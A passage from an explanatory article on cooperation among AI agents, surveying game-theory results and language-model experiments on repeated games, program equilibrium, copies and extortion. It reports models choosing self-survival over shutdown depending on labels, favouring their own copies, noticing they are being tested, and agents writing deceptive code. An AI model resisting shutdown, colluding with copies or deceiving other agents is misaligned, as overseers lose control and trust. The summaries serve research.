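Gemini's cooperation fell, as the theory predicts, and the number of Gemini agents in the shortest games grew from 2 to 16. The other 8 survivors played a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting. GPT-4o mini cooperated most when it had the least reason to, and it died out by the third phase. In one explanation of its choice, it cited the 75% chance that the game would end but cooperated anyway to build trust.

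Cooperating was not a mistake in the longer games. At δ = 0.9, GPT-4o mini grew from 2 agents to 3, while Gemini stayed at 2. The winner, which grew from 2 agents to 7, was a small Bayesian program that updated the probabilities of just four types of opponent and played the best response to the most likely one. The language models were small ones from 2024 and 2025. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so a difference of one agent means little, but Gemini's drop from 77% cooperation to 2% is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

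### Retaliation and forgiveness

Grim trigger is risky if agents make mistakes, because one accidental defection ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other agent's previous move, limits the damage because it cooperates again as soon as the other agent does. It became famous when it beat more elaborate programs in tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980.

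Milder punishment also deters less. An agent that defects once against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperation gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round, so the punishment deters it only if 3δ ≥ 2, which means δ ≥ 0.67.

Mistakes still hurt two tit-for-tat agents. After one accidental defection, they take turns retaliating, so each alternates between 5 and 0 points and averages 2.5 instead of 3, until another mistake changes the pattern. Generous tit-for-tat ends the retaliation by forgiving some defections at random. If both agents forgive 10% of the time, as in Payne and Alloui-Cros's version, a mistake sets off nine retaliations on average. More forgiveness would end the retaliation sooner but could invite exploitation. If an agent forgives more than a third of defections, even a partner that values future rounds as much as the current one can profit from an occasional defection,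 because its expected loss in the next round is less than the 2 points it gains by defecting.

Both models in the tournaments became more forgiving with more noise. With δ at 0.9, Gemini cooperated after 3.4% of the rounds in which its opponent had exploited it, and GPT-4o mini after 15.5%. These rates rose to 11.0% and 23.4% when Payne and Alloui-Cros kept adding an agent that moved at random.

GPT-4 appeared much less forgiving in an experiment from *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025). Five models played ten-round games against one another and against simple programs. One program defected in the first round of a prisoner's dilemma and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again after that defection.

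GPT-4 may have been exploiting its partner rather than holding a grudge. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance exactly what the program would do, it defected in every round. Defecting against a cooperator earned 10 points a round instead of 8. A selfish agent has no reason to resume cooperating with a partner that cooperates whatever happens, so the test can't distinguish resentment from exploitation. GPT-4 did start to cooperate again when the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes, although the payoffs stayed the same.

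Repeated games can also reward taking turns. In Akata and colleagues' version of the battle of the sexes, both players got nothing unless they chose the same option, in which case one got 10 points and the other 7. GPT-4 played against a program that alternated between the two options, so it could have averaged 8.5 points by alternating too. It predicted the alternation correctly from the fifth round but kept choosing the option it preferred, which averages 5 points. When prompted to predict the program's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate. Akata and colleagues then had 195 people play against GPT-4 with and without this step. The step raised people's scores in the battle of the sexes, but in the prisoner's dilemma it only made mutual cooperation slightly more common and left their scores about the same.

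### When the agents know which round is the last

The threshold for δ applies only if the agents never know that they are in the final round. In a game known to last ten rounds, nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so selfish agents defect in that round whatever has happened before. They therefore have no reason to cooperate in round nine either, and the same argument, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round.

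Backward induction is a best response only to agents that are also expected to follow it, and it scores poorly against many real opponents. With the usual payoffs, an agent that always defects earns 5 + 9 = 14 points in ten rounds against tit-for-tat, while one that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last earns 27 + 5 = 32.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) recorded how 25 models behaved in games with a known end. In ten-round games such as the prisoner's dilemma, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round one and more than 54% of the time up to round nine, but never in round ten. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated at the start and still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10% to 20% for people.

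Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but allows that it may just not apply backward induction. The second explanation needs fewer assumptions. Opus 4.6 played close to tit-for-tat, cooperating 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent defected. An agent that copies its opponents cooperates in round ten about as often as they did in round nine, so the 57% cooperation rate in round ten may mainly reflect whom the model was playing.

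By contrast, Anthropic found that agents that could talk to one another during a repeated prisoner's dilemma all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their rewards. Anthropic attributes this to the agents' similarity, but it reported the result in a single sentence, without giving the payoffs, the number of rounds or how often this happened.

Backward induction may explain why agents that agree to cooperate defect early. Suppose two agents have agreed to cooperate for ten rounds, but each privately plans to defect in the last. An agent that expects this gains by defecting in round nine. If it expects the other agent to reason the same way, it gains by defecting in round eight instead. An agent that starts defecting one round before its partner gets 5 in that round. Agents that reason alike work back the same number of rounds, so they start defecting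 together and each get 1 per round from then on. Talking doesn't prevent this, because agents can break a promise to cooperate without penalty.

Cooperation among language models was much more stable in Payne and Alloui-Cros's last tournament, where agents built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku played one another, the Bayesian program and a random player. All three models cooperated more than 92% of the time. The difference might be because each game had a 10% chance of ending after every round, or because the agents were built on models from three different companies.

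### Reputation, mediators and contracts

Many agents will rarely meet the same partner twice. The threat of retaliation can still sustain cooperation if new partners can see how an agent treated others, because an agent that defects today may lose the cooperation of its next partner.

Deciding what the record should contain is harder. Suppose A defects against B because B is a known cheat. If C sees only that A defected, C will punish A, so agents that punish cheats get bad reputations themselves. If C can also see B's record, it can tell justified punishment from cheating. Tewolde and colleagues note that this extra information about B helps in theory, although human behaviour seems to fit rules based only on the partner's own actions.

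The study compared repetition and reputation with two other arrangements, mediators and contracts. A mediator is a public program that players can let move for them. It can be set to cooperate if every player delegates to it, and to defect on behalf of those who delegated if anyone doesn't. A contract changes the payoffs through payments between the players. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. If a contract makes a lone defector pay the cooperator 2, each player gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so cooperating is always the better choice.

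Six language models played the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other's price. Each model was prompted to maximise its own points. In the repeated games, δ was 0.8 and the models saw the previous three rounds. The models designed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use. In the table, 0% means everyone got the payoff for mutual defection, and 100% means everyone got the payoff for full cooperation.

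| Arrangement | Equal mix of the models | After better-scoring models replace the others |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 7% | 2% |
| Same partner every round | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, showing their own past rounds | 32% | Not calculated |
| New partners, also showing their past partners' records | 23% | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

All these arrangements can support full cooperation in equilibrium, so the differences in results come from how the models used them. The last column gives results from a simulation in which users switch to whichever model earns more. The models don't learn during the simulation, so only their shares of the population change. In it, models that sustain cooperation do well under these arrangements, while in single games users' switching makes a poor outcome worse.

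Unlike repetition, mediators and contracts also need someone to enforce them. If an agent can take back the move it delegated to the mediator, or refuse a payment the contract requires, the agents are in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma again.

Varying the chance of another round between 0.7 and 0.9 hardly affected cooperation between fixed partners in the prisoner's dilemma. With these payoffs, self-interested players can sustain cooperation when that chance is at least (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.5. All the values tested were above this threshold, so the result doesn't mean that the models ignored the future.

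The results for reputation are harder to reconcile with theory. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet, which gives an agent little reason to build a good record. Cooperation also rose when another round became less likely, although this should make a reputation less valuable. The models may have had trouble using longer records, which would also explain why adding information about past partners seemed to do harm. However, the difference between the averages with and without that information is smaller than the uncertainty in them.

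### Do more capable models cooperate less?

Two papers, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) and *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), are the main sources for the claim that models trained to reason at length cooperate less than other models. According to Tewolde and colleagues' summary of these papers, reasoning models adopt more selfish strategies, such as free-riding on others' contributions to a common pot.

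Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models almost always defected in single games, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, cooperated about half the time in three of the four games. The researchers speculate that developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models, which would make models that answer immediately behave the same way.

In Affonso's data, extended reasoning made almost no difference to how often a model cooperated. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 28.5% of choices without it and 26.5% with it, and the rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without it were half a percentage point apart. Newer models didn't consistently cooperate less. Cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3 among Google's Flash models.

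Larger models looked more cooperative, but the evidence for this is weaker. Claude's Sonnet and Opus models cooperated 69% to 72% of the time, and the smaller Haiku models about 40%. But Affonso tested most of the larger models only against fixed programs, once per combination, while the smaller ones also played one another. A model that reciprocates will cooperate less when more of its opponents defect, even if its policy is the same.

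A cooperation rate alone also can't show whether a model is playing well. If the prompt tells a model to maximise its own points in a single prisoner's dilemma, the correct choice is to defect, and a more capable model should do so more reliably. In Tewolde and colleagues' study, GPT-4o, the weakest model, did worst when cooperation was in its interest. When models could delegate to a mediator, GPT-4o got 24% of the possible gain, while the Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 models got 76% to 87%. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the best choice but randomised anyway, to "stay unpredictable".

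The evidence therefore fits the narrower claim that more capable models are better at finding the action that earns the most under their instructions. GPT-5 Nano doesn't fit even this claim very well. It cooperated only 2% of the time after its opponent had cooperated, which gives up most of what an agent could earn from tit-for-tat.

### How far the prompt determines the result

In most of the prompt variants that Akata and colleagues tested, GPT-4 still did not return to cooperation after the other player defected. They relabelled the options, changed their order, counted payoffs in points, dollars or coins, and added cover stories about a cooking competition and a joint project. Mutual cooperation stayed at or below 10% in all but two variants of the labels and units, both of which used coins. Adding one sentence about possible mistakes had a larger effect than any of these changes.

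Some cover stories affect cooperation more than others. In *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, GPT-4 cooperated in a single prisoner's dilemma when the prompt described it as sharing between friends. It reasoned that it should be especially careful not to damage the friendship because there would be no later round in which to repair it. In the usual argument, later rounds give agents a reason to cooperate, but GPT-4 treated their absence as a reason. This makes sense only if the model gives weight to something besides the payoffs in the table.

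Older models were also more cooperative from the start. According to *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do in repeated games. Prompt wording alone can't explain the differences Affonso found, since all 25 models received the same neutral description and their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. Affonso planned to repeat the tests with cover stories, stated goals and assigned personalities, but didn't run these on a large scale. Payoff scaling greatly changed the behaviour of Han and colleagues' models, and in opposite directions for different models, so changing the prompt could also change how the models rank on cooperation.

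## What changes when agents are copies or can read each other's code?

Agents that expect to meet again can reward or punish each other for earlier actions, but agents that meet only once can't. In a single prisoner's dilemma, each agent does better by defecting, whatever it predicts the other will do, provided the other's action doesn't depend on its own. That condition may not hold if the other agent can read its code beforehand.

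Suppose agent B examines agent A before either acts, predicts A's action correctly with probability q, and cooperates only if it expects A to cooperate. If A is a cooperator, it earns 3q on average. If A is a defector, B wrongly expects it to cooperate with probability 1 − q, so A earns 5(1 − q) + 1q = 5 − 4q on average. A does better as a cooperator if 7q > 5, that is, if B is right more than about 71% of the time.

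B also has an incentive to defect, because it would earn most by defecting when it predicts that A will cooperate. The arrangement is therefore stable only if A can in turn check that B will reciprocate. Computer programs make this check possible in principle, since a program's code specifies in advance how it will respond.

### Cooperating with an identical program

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies a game in which players submit programs instead of choosing actions. Each program can read the other's text before it outputs an action. The paper builds on John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read and compare. Both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

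When both players submit this rule, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ and the other program defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching alone, so the pair is a program equilibrium, an equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a player can change its action while the other's stays the same. Here, a player has to change its program to change its action, and the other program responds by defecting.

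Mutual defection can still be an equilibrium when agents can read each other's code. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that if a pair of definite actions is an equilibrium of the original game, then programs that always take those actions are also in equilibrium.

Tennenholtz also proved a single-game counterpart of the folk theorem. The players can reach any payoffs that their separate choices, random or not, could produce, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if everyone else tried to hold its payoff down. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1. The programs carry out the agreed actions if all the texts match, and punish any player whose text differs. The lopsided split from the repeated game, in which A averages 4 and B averages 1.5, is possible here too, because B would get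 at most 1 by submitting any other program.

The rule's weakness is that it compares text. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A program could carry a list of other texts it accepts, but someone would have to anticipate each one. Two companies that wrote their agents separately would almost never produce matching code.

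### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that respond to what another program does, regardless of how it was written. Their FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, no other program can exploit FairBot.

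When two FairBots meet, whether each cooperates depends on whether it finds a proof that the other cooperates. This looks circular, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem consistent with the rule. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, determines which outcome occurs. It states that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then it can prove S. Here, S is the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

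1. If S is provable, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates.
2. Each FairBot then cooperates, because that is its rule, so S is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 follow from the programs' code, so the system can prove that S is true if it is provable.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove S.
5. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

The result holds even if the two programs are written in different programming languages. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, scoring 3 when it could have scored 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, which passes this test, but defects against an unconditional cooperator, which fails it.

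A real program can search only for proofs up to some length. Two FairBots with limited searches still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues verified results of this kind with Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs. They also answered a question that earlier work had left open, about what happens when "defect unless I can prove that you cooperate" plays "cooperate unless I can prove that you defect". The two programs are mirror images with the actions swapped, so they must act differently. The program that defects by default never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, and the program that cooperates by default gets 0.

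Limits on proof searches can also prevent cooperation. Some programs cooperate only because their own search for a proof fails, and proving that a search will fail may take a longer proof than the limit allows. An agent could then defect against a partner that would have cooperated. Duclaux and colleagues trace several such cases to an unsolved problem about the length of proofs.

Analysing unfamiliar code has also worked poorly in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three finishers ignored the code and played randomly.

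### Cooperating after a simulation

An agent can also run the other program to see what it does, which is usually easier than proving anything about it. But if A runs B to decide what to do, and B runs A, the simulations never end. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies its action.

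If two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates immediately. All the others copy that choice, so both programs are certain to cooperate. The chain averages 1/ε program runs, or 20 if ε is 0.05.

If a program always defects against this one, this one cooperates with probability ε. The defector therefore earns 5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε, or 1.2 if ε is 0.05, much less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. Occasional defection is harder to deter. A program that defects with a small probability d gains about 2d, since it gets 5 instead of 3 when it defects. Its opponent copies the defection with probability (1 − ε)d, and each copied defection reduces the program's payoff by 3. The program therefore gains nothing overall by defecting if 3(1 − ε) ≥ 2, which means ε is at most one third.

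Tit-for-tat needs at least a two-thirds chance of another round for the same reason. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat because it starts by cooperating and then copies what the opponent did in the "last round", except that the earlier rounds are simulated.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that simulating the other agent works even when its program is hard to interpret. That would include neural networks, whose weights nobody can read like ordinary code. But one agent would need the other's weights, prompt and tools to simulate it faithfully. The simulation would also have to be indistinguishable from the real encounter. Otherwise the other agent could cooperate whenever it detects a simulation and defect when the payoffs are real.

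### Seeing only part of the other agent

Companies are unlikely to give competitors their agents' full code, but agents may still learn something about how alike they are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) introduced games in which each program receives a single number measuring how similar the two programs are, and uses it to set its chance of cooperating.

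A simplified version shows why a rough measure can be enough. Suppose each agent separately gets a reading of "alike" or "different" that is right 90% of the time, and cooperates if it reads "alike". Two agents with this rule both cooperate in 81% of games. Each is the lone defector in 9% and the lone cooperator in another 9%, and both defect in the remaining 1%. Each agent's average payoff is therefore 0.81 × 3 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.89. If an agent that always defects plays against one using the rule, its partner misreads it as "alike" and cooperates only 10% of the time, so the defector averages 1.4. Against such a partner, the rule does better than always defecting as long as the readings are more than about 63% accurate.

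A measure of similarity between programs has to detect differences that affect behavior. Changing one line can make a copy defect while leaving its text almost identical to the original. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other observes, stable pairs of programs can lead only to outcomes that were already equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

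They also simulated populations of eight kinds of program that had partial information about one another, and better-scoring kinds became more common. A program cooperated if it was confident enough that it faced one it would cooperate with. When the required confidence was 80% and the information was about behaviour, cooperation appeared abruptly. Every equilibrium was mutual defection when 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity was removed, but at 48% full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. The threshold was 14% for programs that required only 50% confidence and 100% for those that required certainty.

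The exact thresholds are weak evidence about other agents, since they come from eight chosen programs and one payoff table. They also depend on an assumption about the unsolved proof-length problem. Under the opposite assumption, populations still cooperated when they had enough information, but there was no single threshold.

### Racing to commit first

An agent whose code is visible can also use that code to commit to a demand. Suppose two agents are dividing 10 credits, and each can insist on 8 or be flexible. Two flexible agents get 5 each. If only one insists, it gets 8 and the other gets 2, and if both insist, neither gets anything. If A's program always insists and B reads it before choosing, B does best by being flexible and accepting 2. Each agent therefore wants to commit before the other does. An agent may even gain by refusing to read the other's code, because a commitment it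 hasn't seen can't influence its choice.

Suppose each agent decides whether to commit before looking, and expects the other to commit with probability x. Committing earns 8(1 − x) on average, while waiting and adapting earns 5(1 − x) + 2x. Committing is better if x is below 0.6, so in the equilibrium where both agents behave alike, each commits 60% of the time. Both therefore commit in 36% of negotiations, and each averages 3.2 credits instead of the 5 it would get if both waited.

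Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't remove this danger. Each agent in this game can guarantee itself 2, so the program equilibria include the even split and also outcomes where one agent gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each agent has a reason to commit to the equilibrium it prefers, and the earlier it commits, the less it knows about the other's commitments. This argument is theoretical and assumes that commitments are irrevocable. If an owner can replace a program after a failed negotiation, the other side has less reason to give in to that program.

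### Language models that read code and strategies

Language models may make visible code more useful, because they can read programs that weren't designed for formal proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. After the researchers removed comments and replaced the programs' names, OpenAI's o4-mini answered correctly for 88.0% of the programs. It still answered correctly for 84.2% when they also scrambled all the remaining names in the code, so it can't have relied mainly on labels such as "tit-for-tat". But the partner in this test ignored the other program's code, so the models never had to reason about two programs that read each other.

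In a second experiment, agents built on Kimi K2 wrote programs that could read each other's code. Each pair of programs played a ten-round game, and then the agents rewrote them, ten times in all. The programs used the opponent's code most at the start and much less later. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved toward simple versions of tit-for-tat, which work without access to code, so the experiment can't show that visible code produced the cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning agents that were transparent to each other failed to learn to cooperate.

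Visible code can also mislead. Agents told to deceive when it helped sometimes wrote programs that seemed designed mainly to fool the reader. This didn't earn them much more than their opponents. In a simulated population where better-scoring agents became more common, though, both deceptive and cooperative agents could persist in the prisoner's dilemma. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, agents told only to maximise their payoff displaced both.

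Glass replaced code with strategies in plain English. In each encounter, one player chose whether to share 60 units equally or keep them all, and the players then swapped roles. Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and decided which choice the choosing player's strategy implied. Nine strategies played one another and themselves. The winner, Mirror, shared with anyone who would share with it, and scored 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always keeping everything came last with 40.4.

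When two Mirrors meet, mutual sharing and mutual taking both fit their rule, as with two FairBots. Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate, but here the language model chose sharing without such a proof. Glass describes this as a disposition of the arena rather than a property of the strategy. Conditional cooperators also punished different behavior. One strategy took from anyone who shared with exploiters and another took from anyone who would take from an unconditional cooperator, so the two took from each other.

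The tournament favoured cooperation in two ways. Under Glass's utility function, a player gained about five times as much from receiving half the money as it lost by sharing. A neutral judge also carried out every strategy as written, so no player could promise to share and then take everything. Two other models agreed with more than 96% of the judge's decisions, so the results are unlikely to come from a quirk of one model. That agreement doesn't address the effects of the payoffs or the enforcement.

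### Should an agent cooperate with its copy?

Two agents may know that they are copies of the same model without being able to read or run each other's code. Theories of rational choice disagree about whether such agents should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

An agent that follows causal decision theory judges an action by what it causes. The copy runs separately, so the agent's choice has no effect on it, and the agent defects as it would against a stranger. Both copies reason this way, so each gets 1.

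Under evidential decision theory, an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do, as Meulemans and colleagues' embedded agents do. If the copy makes the same choice with probability r, the expected payoff is 3r for cooperating and 5 − 4r for defecting, so the agent cooperates when r is above 5/7. This is the same calculation as for the agent that faced a good predictor, with r replacing the predictor's accuracy.

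Barasz and colleagues credit Anatol Rapoport with an older argument for cooperating. Two rational players in the same position must reach the same conclusion, just as two good students get the same answer to the same sum. The economist Ken Binmore objected that a rational player must also be able to handle opponents who reason differently, and to exploit their mistakes. The argument is weaker still for agents that are only similar. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, most of the philosophical literature concerns exact copies.

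A developer who sets the policy of both copies can avoid the dispute. Changing the policy changes what both agents do, so a cooperative policy is better even by causal reasoning, because it gives each agent 3 instead of 1. Tennenholtz's players are in a similar position, because they choose a program before the other program reads it. The theories differ on whether an agent that is already running should depart from its policy just once.

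Copies of a language model also act less alike than the copies philosophers imagine, because they have different prompts and histories and usually pick their words partly at random. Suppose two copies each cooperate with a known probability of 0.7 and draw independently. If one copy learns that it has cooperated, the chance that the other cooperates is still 0.7. An evidential agent that knew this would defect too.

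### How current models treat their copies

Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, tested how three models treat agents that resemble them to varying degrees. They told each model that it was one of many instances that earn credits by completing tasks. Each instance pays 10 credits in upkeep every round and is permanently shut down if its balance falls below zero. The model then chose between two packages of work and pay for itself and another agent.

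The prompt described the other agent as the model's "continuation", its "fork", the same model with a different history, or a different model. Some of the different models were described as having similar goals or similar capabilities, and one as mostly spending its spare credits on video games. In both the continuation and fork descriptions, the other agent had the same weights and context as the model, and only the word "continuation" or "fork" differed.

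In the baseline condition, the other agent would never learn of the choice. In the second, all choices were public and future partners could see them. In the third, the prompt described a training evaluation in which each model's reward was its accumulated credits, averaged over many runs.

| Model | Baseline | Public choices | Average credits count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Valued credits for its continuation, its fork or a model with similar goals as highly as its own, and others' credits less | Gave others more | Mostly took credits for itself |
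| GLM 5.3 | Showed some concern for every kind of agent | Gave more to agents unlike itself | Cooperated less with every kind |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Valued nearly everyone's credits as highly as its own | Changed little | Valued credits for its continuation and fork above those for others |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 both gave more when their choices were public, so Perrault and Wilder conclude that they combined some concern for others with an interest in reputation and reciprocity. Fable's cooperation seemed to depend little on what it could get in return. The main exception was that Fable was more willing to allow the shutdown of the agent that played video games. Knowing an agent's motive helps predict its behavior, since an agent that cares about its copies should keep helping them when their interests conflict with its own, while one that helps them only because they share its goals should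 stop.

In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol had 9 credits and could either take 1 more, just enough to survive the round, or let itself be shut down so that another agent received 10,000. It usually accepted the shutdown when the other agent was called its "continuation", but almost never when it was called its "fork". The two agents were the same in every practical respect, so the difference came from the wording. Perrault and Wilder take this as evidence that the model cares more about agents that seem closer to it, but it is equally good evidence that the model's choices depend on labels.

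Fable was the only model that responded to the average-score instruction by favouring its copies, although GPT-5.6 Sol still gave some weight to its continuation's credits. Perrault and Wilder interpret Fable's choice as a form of equilibrium behaviour, in which it benefits the agents that behave most like it. A simpler reading is that Fable was just maximising its own score. The instruction didn't specify whether "each model" meant a single instance or every instance with the same weights, and if Fable took it to mean all of them, its copies' credits counted towards its score. This would also explain why Fable became more willing to let copies shut down in exchange for credits. The task was not a prisoner's dilemma between copies, since the other agent didn't choose how to divide the credits.

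The models could probably tell that the setting was artificial. In the baseline, 19% of GLM's responses and 4% of Fable's mentioned that it might be a test or simulation. The shares were only 46% and 29% when the prompt stated that it was an evaluation, so models evidently don't always mention it even when they have been told. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned it in 4 of 400 responses across all conditions, but the researchers could see only summaries of its reasoning and Fable's. Perrault and Wilder warn that current models' attitudes toward other agents change dramatically with the framing of the task and the role it suggests. They offer the experiment mainly as a method for studying future agents with more settled dispositions.

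## How can an agent steer what another agent learns?

An agent that learns from experience repeats actions that have brought it rewards. In a game, those rewards depend partly on what the other players do, so the other players can influence what it learns. Opponent shaping means choosing actions for their effect on what another agent will learn to do. The shaper doesn't have to learn, since following a fixed rule can be enough.

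### Extortion by a fixed rule

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) found such rules for a prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end. The extorter cooperates with a probability that depends only on what happened in the previous round. In the version below, its surplus is three times its opponent's, where a player's surplus is what it earns above the 1 point for mutual defection.

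| Previous round | Extorter's surplus minus 3 × opponent's surplus | Chance that the extorter cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

Dividing the middle column by 26 gives the change in the extorter's chance of cooperating from one round to the next. If both players cooperate, for example, that chance falls from 1 to 1 − 4/26 = 11/13. If only the opponent cooperates, it rises from 0 to 7/26. In a long game these changes must average zero, because a cooperation rate can't keep rising or falling forever. The middle column must therefore also average zero, which means the extorter's average surplus is three times the opponent's, whatever the opponent does. Press and Dyson proved this by making a determinant equal zero,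 so they called the rules zero-determinant strategies.

If the opponent always defects, both players get 1 point a round. If it cooperates at random half the time, it averages 1.52 and the extorter 2.56. If it always cooperates, it averages 1.91 and the extorter 3.73. The opponent can't raise its own score without raising the extorter's by three times as much, and it scores highest by always cooperating, although two ordinary cooperators would get 3 each. A longer memory doesn't help, because Press and Dyson proved that against a player that remembers one round, any strategy with a longer memory scores the same as some strategy that also remembers one round.

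The opponent can end up cooperating without understanding the extorter's strategy. In simulations with an extortion factor of 5, Press and Dyson let the opponent make small changes to its policy that raised its own score. In every run the opponent ended up cooperating fully, which earned it 1.59 points a round and the extorter 3.94. They didn't prove that every learner would do so. There is also a limit to how much the extorter can demand, because as the factor grows, the opponent's best score falls towards 1 and it has less reason to cooperate.

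An opponent that thinks the extorter might change its rule can refuse to cooperate, which hurts both, in the hope of a better offer. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. But if the extorter has set its rule and won't reconsider it, refusing achieves nothing. Experiments with people fit this reasoning. According to *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones when the games were long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs ended up averaging more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation.

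### Extorters among themselves

When two extorters meet, each one's surplus has to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both are zero. As the last row of the table shows, neither extorter ever cooperates after mutual defection, so once they have both defected they never stop. Adami and Hintze (2012) concluded in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* that extortion can't be stable in a population where better-scoring strategies spread, because any strategy that gives in to extorters earns more from them than they earn from each other.

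Suppose a population consists of extorters and agents that always cooperate, and any two agents are equally likely to meet. If a share *e* are extorters, an extorter averages a payoff of 1*e* + 3.73(1 − *e*) and a cooperator averages 1.91*e* + 3(1 − *e*). Extorters do better than cooperators only while *e* is below 4/9, or about 44%.

A strategy can win every match and still die out. Adami and Hintze studied a related strategy that holds its opponent's score at 2 whatever the opponent does. It averaged about 2.45 against Pavlov, a strategy that repeats its last action after a good result and switches after a bad one. Pavlov drove it to extinction from every starting mix, because two Pavlov players earn 3 each when they play each other. Extorters could avoid this problem if they could recognise one another and cooperate, but Adami and Hintze expect other strategies to evolve ways around the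 recognition.

Extortion can nevertheless help a population start to cooperate. An extorter scores as much among constant defectors as they do, so extorters can spread there by chance. Once they are common, cooperating becomes the better choice, because an agent facing an extorter scores 1.91 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, found that in large populations extortion was a temporary stage on the way to generous strategies. When they excluded extorters from their simulations, average payoffs fell at every population size. Extortion could last in very small populations, where beating one's opponent matters more than scoring well; in a population of two, the extorter always comes out ahead.

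### Anticipating the next learning step

The extorter's rule comes from a formula for one game. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) looks for a general way for a learning agent to discover how to influence another learner. The paper compares its method with naive learning, in which each agent treats the other's policy as fixed and adjusts its own to increase its reward.

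Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that set the two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be the agents' expected total rewards. For simplicity, suppose each policy is a single number. Agent 2 is a naive learner, so its next step is

Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂,

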